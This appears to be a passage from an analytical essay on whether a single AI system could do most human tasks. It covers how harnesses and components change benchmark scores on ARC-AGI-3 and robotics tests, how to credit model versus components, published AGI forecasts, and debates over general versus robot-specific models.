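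Wang and colleagues also tried three ways of reusing experience and compared them with the configuration that scored 38.0. The score was 39.9 with pictures from a successful attempt at the same task, 35.2 with a written record of that attempt, and 37.0 with a library of skills that a Codex agent wrote and revised after watching practice runs. All three raised the cost of an attempt.

Experience can change a robot's behaviour without changing the result. In a Mahjong task, the robot has to flip a tile and add it to a row, which takes two arms. Without a demonstration, Astra never passed the tile from one arm to the other. With one, it copied the handover but then knocked over the row while pushing the tile into place, so it still scored zero. The skill library reduced empty grasps from 47 to 33 in the reviewed attempts, but it didn't raise the overall score either. However, Astra practised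 each task only once, while other groups that report clear gains from self-written skills gave their systems much more practice.

### One model, two scores on the same games

Persistence mattered even more in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

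In the standard harness, the model keeps only what it writes down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features to retain the model's private reasoning between requests and to compress long conversations. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but the adapter scored higher at every setting. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7 per cent, compared with 35.2 per cent for the standard harness. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

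OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

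TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that an assembled system scored 99.9 per cent, whereas OpenAI sells a model. The article is right about measurement. News reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7. The article is less convincing about how much credit the model deserves. The adapter was not built around these games, and the reasoning it retained came from Astra's own weights, so Astra deserves credit just as a person does who solves a puzzle by remembering how it works. However, ARC Prize could not read the retained reasoning to check what it contained.

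In a third harness, Astra could also run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and another for moving patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers could not run code. That is sensible when comparing Astra with those testers, but Astra wrote these programs itself while playing, so they contain very little of anyone else's work on the game.

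### Two tests of credit

Experimenters can keep the components fixed and change the model, or keep the model fixed and remove a component. If S(m, c) is the score of model m with components c, the two tests measure

S(m₁, c) − S(m₀, c)

S(m, c) − S(m, c without k)

where m₀ and m₁ are two models and k is the component removed.

Chen and colleagues tested three models in the same agent on 130 simulated tasks from LIBERO. The agent had three robot tools, for taking pictures, marking a point and moving the arm. Within five attempts at each task, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 62 tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra solved 83 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 117. The tools were the same, so the difference must come from the models.

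Scores differ even more on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent, Sol 7.8 and Astra 62.7, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2 for that model. Astra also outscored GPT-5.5 in RoboDojo, where both used the same path planner.

A small difference between models' scores would not prove that the components produced the results, because the models might be equally good. The four models that Huang and colleagues tested on one harness scored within ten points of each other, but all four were recent and strong, so the test needs a weak model too. The test can also be unfair to a model trained for a different harness. For example, OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards this reasoning removes information they rely on.

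Huang and colleagues also removed components from Astra's harness one at a time. Astra put a block in a box on all four layouts when it had its history, but on only two without it. On the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed attempts to place it. On ten other tasks, removing the description of the gripper's shape lowered the number of successes from nine to seven and tripled the average number of decisions, from 16.7 to 51.6. Removing depth lowered the number of successes from nine to eight. With one attempt per task, a drop of one or two could be chance.

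Even if performance fell sharply when a component was removed, that would show only that the system needed it. A bookkeeper may need her glasses to do the accounts, but she is still the one doing them. Changing the model is a better way to tell which part does the task. In a system with a chess engine attached, for example, changing the model would barely affect the play, because the engine chooses the moves.

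In the Galbot Team's hybrid of Astra and π0.5, what each model contributes depends on the tasks. Both contributed on RoboDojo, where the hybrid beat either model alone. On RoboLab, Astra did slightly better without π0.5, so the hybrid's success there is due to Astra.

Running every model in every harness would combine the two tests and show whether a component helps some models more than others. *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, pairs models with different harnesses for this reason. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 in seven harnesses on all 85 of its tasks, three times each.

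### When a component contains the answer

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a deliberately extreme example in which the benchmark's designers released a "harness" that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying moves that people had made. The score comes from those players' skill, so changing the model would not affect it, but the system would lose the ability without the recorded moves.

If components like this were allowed, the claim about one system would be true but worthless, because any program that can start a recording could do every task for which somebody had recorded the right actions. The external memory that Schuurmans added to Flan-U-PaLM raises the same problem more generally, since the model could then run any program that somebody had already written.

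Most cases are less obvious. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that people can raise a model's score by writing many instructions into the harness or choosing its tools by hand, without making the model better at anything else. NVIDIA reports that its AVO system raised Claude Opus 5's score on the benchmark from a baseline of 30 per cent to 100 per cent, and calls the design general-purpose. Running the same system, unchanged, on unrelated work would be a good test of that description.

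A reasonable limit is that people must choose the components before they know which tasks they will test, and must use the same components for many unrelated tasks. A camera, a notebook and a Python interpreter meet this condition, but a recording of one game does not. A cookbook also meets it, because a cook with a recipe still has to chop the onions and notice when they burn.

Wang and colleagues similarly switched off web search so that Astra could not look up the benchmark, and they left reused experience out of their final harness because it came from the tasks they were scoring. They also rewrote five task descriptions to state exactly what the scoring software checks. This raised the average on the 42 reviewed attempts only from 54.0 to 55.6, and they didn't count the gain.

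The limit also suggests measuring generality by how much work engineers must do to adapt the harness for each new chore. If they need a week each time, the system depends on them for part of every skill. As that work falls towards zero, saying that the system can do a chore "given the right components" assumes little extra engineering.

### Whether notes can replace learning on the job

A new hotel receptionist soon learns which lift sticks and which regular guest wants a quiet room. A model with fixed weights can keep such knowledge only in its history, notes or saved programs. The most important dispute about components is probably whether that is enough, because most jobs involve things that no training data contains.

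Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new memories, a weakness close to the one Vinyals describes. They regard using very long contexts as a workaround that takes a lot of computation.

Part of the case against notes is cost. If a model rereads its whole history at every turn and each turn adds k tokens, then after n turns it has read

k · n(n + 1) / 2

tokens. At 1,000 tokens per turn, 100 turns require about 5 million tokens and 200 turns about 20 million, so doubling the length of a job roughly quadruples the reading. Summaries keep this under control, but they may leave out the detail that matters next month. Notes are also poorly suited to skills that people can't put into words, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

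The best evidence on the other side comes from the games in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI found that Sol learned much better over time once it could remember its earlier reasoning, though its weights never changed. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. So a model with fixed weights can learn the rules of a new game quickly. But the games are small and their rules never vary, whereas a hotel's prices, staff and guests change.

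Results for learning across attempts are mixed. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear benefits on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games when agents revise their own memory and, in one version, also their skills and tools. However, the agents revised their methods on the same games that produced their scores. The skill library that Wang and colleagues tested on RoboDojo brought no such gain.

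In *VICTR*, Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the robot model π0.5 to use demonstrations, then fixed its weights and gave it ten demonstrations of each new task. While the robot works, a second network estimates how far the task has progressed and retrieves a fragment of a demonstration from the same stage. On eight tasks outside the training data, the success rate rose from 6.2 to 23.8 per cent, although the paper's list of contributions gives 2.7 and 25.0. The retrieved examples helped, but about three-quarters of attempts still failed. The demonstrations were also collected in advance, not drawn from the robot's own work, and the model needed training before it could use them.

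If notes are not enough, the solution may be to let the system's weights change as it works. That would be retraining rather than adding a component. Under a strict reading of the rule for one system, a receptionist program that updated its weights every night would count as a different system each morning. It seems better to allow changes that a system makes from its own experience, as long as it can still do its earlier tasks. A program that learned the hotel's routines but forgot how to teach fractions would not have expanded what one system can do.

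The two tests of credit would also work on notes. If a model had worked at a hotel's front desk for a month, taking away its notes would show how much it had learned on the job, and giving them to a weaker model would show how much of the skill was in the notes. The most important comparison for the claim is with a human receptionist who started on the same day.

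## Forecasts of the date and of the form

Published forecasts of human-level AI range from 2027 to 2116. Some of that range reflects disagreement about the technology, but much of it arises because forecasters answered different questions. Some estimated when machines would do every task more cheaply than people, and others when a system would pass four tests, including building a model car.

### Two questions about one system

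Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has two questions that require a single system. A user called Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed the easier one. One unified piece of software has to meet four conditions:

- It holds a typed conversation well enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, which was for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person.
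- It scores at least 90 per cent on a common-sense test that involves working out what the pronouns in a sentence refer to.
- It does as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams.
- It learns the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and explores all 24 rooms, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

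None of this takes a body. The harder question, about the "first general AI system", does include a physical task. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, lists these conditions:

- The system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions to expose the machine.
- It assembles a large model of a Ferrari from written instructions, "when equipped with appropriate actuators".
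- It averages at least 90 per cent on a set of exam questions in dozens of subjects, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and others.
- It solves at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

Manifold's copy also has an older requirement of 75 per cent in every exam subject. The March 2026 version, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, omits that requirement.

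The actuators are a component in the sense used so far, because someone else may supply them. "Unified" means that the system can, for example, explain its exam answers or describe its progress on the car, and the word is meant to exclude a set of specialised parts "cobbled together". A language model that hands the building work to a separate robot policy could probably do both, but it would also look rather like a set of specialised parts, so someone would have to judge whether it was unified.

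The model car test is also weaker than it sounds, because a single demonstration is enough. A robot with a 1 per cent chance of finishing the kit on each attempt would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The question can even resolve without a demonstration if developers credibly state that their system meets all the conditions.

The table gives the median forecasts at different times. The 2022 figures come from a summary by Hadshar, written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Longterm Wiki is the source for March 2026. The February 2025 figure is from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the rest are from other copies of the site.

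| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | |
| July 2026 | | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Over four years, the forecast date for weakly general AI hardly changed, while the date for the first general system moved nine or ten years earlier. The expected gap between the two shrank from about twelve years to about three. Forecasters may now see robotics as less of an obstacle. But the question about the first general system also includes a harder conversation test, so its requirement that a robot assemble a model car can't account for the whole gap.

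The median forecast date for the first general system also moved three years later during 2025 and two years earlier between July and October 2026. GPT-6 Astra's release in those last three months probably explains some of the second shift. Forecasters still put only half their probability between March 2028 and October 2036, with a quarter earlier and a quarter later.

The latest forecasts for weakly general AI put a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some forecasters may think an existing system would meet the conditions if anybody tested it, and others may not have updated their answers. The SAT condition would be hard to check, because outsiders can't count the SAT papers in a company's training data.

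In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to a tournament, but replaced the model car task, which required a robot, with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. According to Hadshar, the median date was 2046 among experts and 2060 among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Both dates were later than the 2040 that Metaculus users were giving at the time for the version with the car, even though removing the robot should have made the date earlier. The choice of forecasters evidently affected the date more than the robot requirement did, although fewer than 60 people answered the tournament's question.

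After the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 13 per cent chance that, by 2070, cheap AI would fully substitute for human labour or transform the world as much as if it did. The year 2070 is ten years after their median date for a system that passes the four tests. More superforecasters answered this later question, and they weren't rewarded for accuracy, so the two forecasts are only roughly comparable. But they clearly didn't think a system that passed the tests would necessarily be able to do people's jobs.

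### Surveys about machines in general

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, questioned 2,778 of them in the autumn of 2023. One group estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and a smaller group estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Specialised machines could satisfy both definitions even if no general one existed. The survey's standard is otherwise much higher than that of the claim about one system, since it covers every task rather than most and requires machines to be better and cheaper than people.

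The combined forecasts gave an even chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047, and an even chance that they could do all occupations by 2116. This 69-year gap is very odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do everything a dentist does should already be able to work as dentists. The surveys of 2016 and 2022 also had gaps of more than sixty years.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made people more cautious. Some may have given the date when firms would replace workers, despite instructions to consider only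 what is feasible. People may also have thought of jobs, but not tasks, as including physical work.

If the last suggestion is right, the gap partly reflects how long researchers think robots will take. The same survey offers some evidence against that suggestion. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts. If respondents had seen physical work as the main obstacle, they would presumably have named more manual jobs, such as plumbing.

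Some of the gap may come from the statistics. Each researcher gave three points, such as a 10 per cent chance within five years, 50 per cent within twenty and 90 per cent within sixty. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve choices. About half the researchers gave probabilities for fixed years, the furthest of which was usually 2073, 50 years ahead. For them, a date such as 2116 depends on how the fitted curve continues past the last year they gave a probability for. The gap is also much smaller at the early end of the averaged curves, which reach a 10 per cent chance in 2027 for all tasks and in 2037 for all occupations.

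The form of the question changed the date for all tasks as well. Researchers asked how likely this was by certain years put a 50% chance 34 years away, while those asked when it would reach certain probabilities put it 17 years away. The 2047 figure combines the two sets of answers and matches neither group's forecast. The combined forecast had been 2060 in the survey a year earlier, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field.

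The answers about particular tasks are easier to interpret. Researchers expected folding laundry to be feasible within ten years, wiring a new house in 17, and researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper in 19. "Feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could build the system in under a year if it chose to. So researchers did not expect every desk task to become feasible before every manual one.

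Müller and Bostrom asked about a more modest achievement, AI that could do most professions at the level of a typical human. Their respondents gave it an even chance by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. That standard is much closer to the claim that one system could do most human tasks, but the answers are now more than a decade old.

### A panel on desk work

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, covers only desk work. It defines artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

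The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. News reports tend to quote 2050 as if it were the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not. But half of 80 per cent is 40 per cent. Experts gave a 75 per cent chance by 2065, again assuming it happens this century, so the overall chance reaches one half somewhere around 2057. (This combines the medians of separate answers, so it is only a rough figure.)

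The panel may be underestimating how quickly AI is improving at software tasks. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on that measure. This suggests that the experts' errors might lean towards expecting progress too late, though it doesn't show that they are wrong about every office job in 2050.

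| Question | What the AI must do | One system? | Physical work? | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass four tests | Yes | No | 2027 |
| First general AI system | Pass three tests and build a model car | Yes | One task | 2030 |
| 2022 tournament | Pass four tests | Yes | No | 2046 (experts), 2060 (superforecasters) |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | Most professions, as well as a typical human | No | Not stated | 2040 to 2050 |
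| 2023 survey, tasks | Every task, better and more cheaply | No | Yes | 2047 |
| 2023 survey, occupations | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | No | Yes | 2116 |
| 2026 panel | Nearly all desk work, better than nine in ten professionals | Yes, one product | No | 2050 (experts), if it happens by 2100 |

No row matches the claim that one system could do most human tasks. A system could build the model Ferrari and pass the exams in the Metaculus question but be unable to make a bed. A system that did most human tasks about as well as an ordinary person would fall well short of the 2026 panel's standard. So an early date from Metaculus and a late one from the panel don't contradict each other.

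### How conditions combine

Every extra condition can only push a date back, and the size of the delay depends on how closely the conditions are linked. Suppose that AI has a 50 per cent chance of passing the conversation test by 2030 and a 50 per cent chance of building the model car by then. If the two are independent, the chance of both is

0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent.

If they are fully correlated, so that whatever progress produces one also produces the other, the chance of both is 50 per cent. For intermediate cases, with a correlation of ρ between the two outcomes, it is

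0.25 + 0.25ρ.

A correlation of 0.6 therefore gives 40 per cent. The range widens with more conditions. Four conditions that are each 80 per cent likely have a 41 per cent chance of all being met if they are independent, and an 80 per cent chance if they are fully correlated.

The correlation a forecaster gives reflects what they think holds AI back. It should be high if they expect one general improvement in reasoning to advance conversation, programming and robotics together, and low if they think progress in robotics depends on better hands, which advances in conversation will not produce.

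So far, different systems could meet the two conditions. Requiring one system adds another factor:

P(one system does both) = P(both are possible) × P(one system does both, if both are possible)

A forecast of when one system will do most tasks depends partly on the form that AI is expected to take. For example, two forecasters might agree that there is a 40 per cent chance of both abilities existing by 2030. One expects general-purpose models to control robots themselves, and gives a 95 per cent chance that a single system will have both abilities if both exist, so her forecast is 38 per cent. The other expects robots to run on separate models and puts the same chance at 20 per cent, so his forecast is 8 per cent. Their forecasts differ almost fivefold, although they agree about how good AI and robots will be.

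### Software first, robots later

People who say that software will come first usually mean that AI will take over screen work before robots can do housework. That is a different question from which version of the claim will come true first. The embodied forecast follows from the software one, so the embodied forecast can't come true later. It could come true much earlier if physical work makes up a large share of the tasks counted.

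The best reason to expect software to lead is that a model can practise on many copies of a program at once and undo its mistakes. Software is also easier to deploy. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) contrasts software, which people can copy, with robots, which they have to build. Even if a laboratory trained a model that could do plumbing and bookkeeping equally well, it would affect bookkeepers' work first.

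But desk work varies widely, and AI could take longer to learn the last few desk tasks than the average manual one. The researchers who expected AI to be able to wire a house before it could write a good machine-learning paper seem to have thought so. Running a hospital department, for example, lacks the fairly clear end point that making a bed has.

### One general model for everything

The case for a single model that also runs robots is that most of the abilities a household robot needs are not specific to robots. It has to understand what its owner wants, recognise a sock and notice that the kettle is already on. A company that has already paid to put these abilities in one model would have to pay again to build them into a separate robot model. With a single model, every improvement would also reach the robot. Aggarwal and Welleck predict that one model will write code and control robots,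 and Astra's first place in RoboDojo also supports the case for a single model.

OpenAI has now reorganised around this view. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reported in Fortune on 13 November that the company had dissolved its separate robotics team. The robotics researchers joined the main research group under Mark Chen, while the applied robotics and hardware staff went to Greg Brockman's Applied organisation. The change came after OpenAI had booked a stand at a robotics conference in Austin that week, and Shao found the stand empty.

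OpenAI says it made the decision because its researchers changed their minds during the year. In January they expected to make progress in robotics by building on models such as Sora, which generated video and so had to capture something of how objects move. Then general-purpose models such as Astra turned out to be directly useful for controlling robots. The company says it is speeding up its work on robotics and still wants to build general-purpose robots. It is developing its own humanoid, which chief executive Sam Altman hopes to show publicly in 2027. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the decision to mean that OpenAI regards robotics as "no longer a special problem".

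Shao also writes that OpenAI has strong reasons to save money. It reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, is looking for new investment and may sell shares to the public in early 2027. Altman had told staff the year before to give up "side quests", and Sora was one of the projects that were cut. The technical and financial explanations are compatible, and outsiders can't tell which was decisive. In any case, closing a specialist team is evidence only of what OpenAI believes. The company had closed an earlier robotics team in 2020 and built a new one four years later. One of OpenAI's founders attributed the 2020 closure to a shortage of robot data and to other methods offering a more efficient route to general AI.

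The researchers' next work will be more informative than which team they are on. If they spend the next two years adding robot recordings to the training of OpenAI's general model, the company will have concluded that robots need their own data after all, but not their own model. If Astra's successors improve at physical tasks without such recordings, that would much more strongly support the idea that robotics is one more use of general intelligence.

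### Separate models for robots

Other companies continue to put large sums into models trained with robots, and their best argument is that more physical data keeps improving the results. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) describes Helix 2.5, a model from the humanoid robot company Figure. Figure sent its robots into 30 unfamiliar homes near San Francisco to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. Figure reports a success rate of 56 per cent, counting only fully completed tasks, compared with 8 per cent for an otherwise identical model without the new pretraining.

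That pretraining uses recordings of people's everyday activity. More than 90,000 people contribute each week, and Figure says they add 35 minutes of experience every second, or about 350,000 hours a week. Performance improved steadily as the amount of data grew. The company has committed an initial $3.5 billion to computing for Helix, with much of the new capacity due from the second half of 2027.

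Figure ran these tests itself and chose the three chores, so the 56 per cent is weak evidence about chores in general. The comparison with 8 per cent is more convincing, because Figure had as much reason to want one version to do well at bed-making as the other, though it may have wanted a large difference between them. The comparison shows that a robot can learn from recordings of human activity and use what it learned in an unfamiliar house. It doesn't show that the recordings have to go into a separate model, and a general-purpose developer could in principle buy or collect the same kind of data.

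Amazon is also using a robot-trained model, FAR-1, but by its own figure on only about 500 robots. Its fleet passed one million robots in June 2025, according to the company's statement in Field Technologies Online's *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet* (2025). Most warehouse robots do one narrow job and don't need a model that could do another.

Some firms combine the two approaches. Epoch AI reports that Figure has connected OpenAI's models to its robots as an "orchestration layer", which decides what the robot should do but doesn't control its movement. Elon Musk has described a similar future role for xAI's Grok in Tesla's Optimus robots. If this arrangement lasts, robots could do most physical work while the strict version of the claim stayed false, because no single set of weights would both decide what to do and control the movement.

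### Neither soon

Brooks has done more than most sceptics to make his doubts testable. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050, and promised to score them every January for 32 years. He labelled some "no earlier than" a given year and others "by" a given year. He also used the label "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

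For robots, he expected dexterous hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. He expected a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. He predicted that a robot that understands people as well as a six-year-old does would not appear in his lifetime. If he is right about the hands, robots will not be able to do many physical tasks until the 2030s, but a simple gripper can already do some, such as folding a shirt.

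His marking scheme favours cautious predictions. A "no earlier than" prediction is correct even if the event happens much later or never, so only his "by" dates commit him to any progress. When he reviewed the list in January 2020, none of his predictions had yet proved too pessimistic, but few of the dates had arrived. He has since admitted that he did not foresee language models.

The best reason for Brooks's view is that a dependable service is harder to build than a demonstration. In a 2026 essay, he writes that making something work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than pleasing the first few dozen customers. He describes a driverless Waymo taxi that dropped him at the wrong place even after he had spent more than twenty minutes on the line to customer support. He now considers language models for office work and humanoid robots for manual work the two areas with the most hype.

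LeCun's doubts are about learning rather than engineering. He thinks models trained mainly to predict text don't understand how the physical world behaves, which a cat learns without any text. On that view, more of the same training will not produce either a competent household robot or a fully competent office worker, and neither forecast can come true without a different method. Astra's results with robots make this view harder to defend than it was a year ago, but they don't refute it, since Astra still does badly at tasks that depend on contact or fingers.

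### What could delay the robots

Some physical constraints limit what a robot can do, while others limit only how many people will ever see one do it, so they don't all affect the same date.

Production belongs mostly to the second group. Denain and Rivière imagine that robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks. Billions of people do physical work, so demand would be almost unlimited, but output would depend on how fast companies could build factories and obtain components. If manufacturers made 100,000 capable robots in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have built about 100 million after ten years and would pass a billion in the fourteenth. These numbers are invented, and real growth might be faster or slower. But a single robot that could do most human tasks would make the claim true, however long it took to build more. Slow production could delay the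 ability itself only indirectly, because fewer robots at work would mean fewer recordings to learn from.

Figure's current robot can carry up to 20 kilograms and run for five hours, according to Fox. It can't lift a frail man out of bed, so better software alone would not qualify it for Brooks's job of eldercare worker. Each hand has a camera in the palm and fingertip sensors that detect a force of about three grams, which partly addresses Brooks's complaint about touch, but nobody has shown that such sensors are enough for a robot to handle a button or a match.

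Unreliability also limits what a robot can do, at least in jobs that consist of many chores. If a robot completed each chore 56 per cent of the time, and its successes were independent, it would finish a list of five without a failure about one time in eighteen. Raising the rate for each chore to 99 per cent would raise the rate for all five to 95 per cent, but the last few percentage points may take longer to gain than the first fifty, because each remaining failure has a different and rarer cause.

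In the 2023 survey, machines have to be cheaper than human workers, while the 2026 panel allows up to five times the cost of human labour. Neither Metaculus question has a cost limit, so forecasters who expect physical work to be possible but expensive have good reason to give Metaculus an earlier date.

Safety approval, like production, restricts use more than ability, but it could also delay evidence of ability. Although developers can test a lifting robot on dummies and then on healthy volunteers, they can't find out whether it lifts patients as safely as a nurse does until a hospital allows it to lift some. Developers can test a spreadsheet agent thousands of times in an afternoon without anyone's permission.
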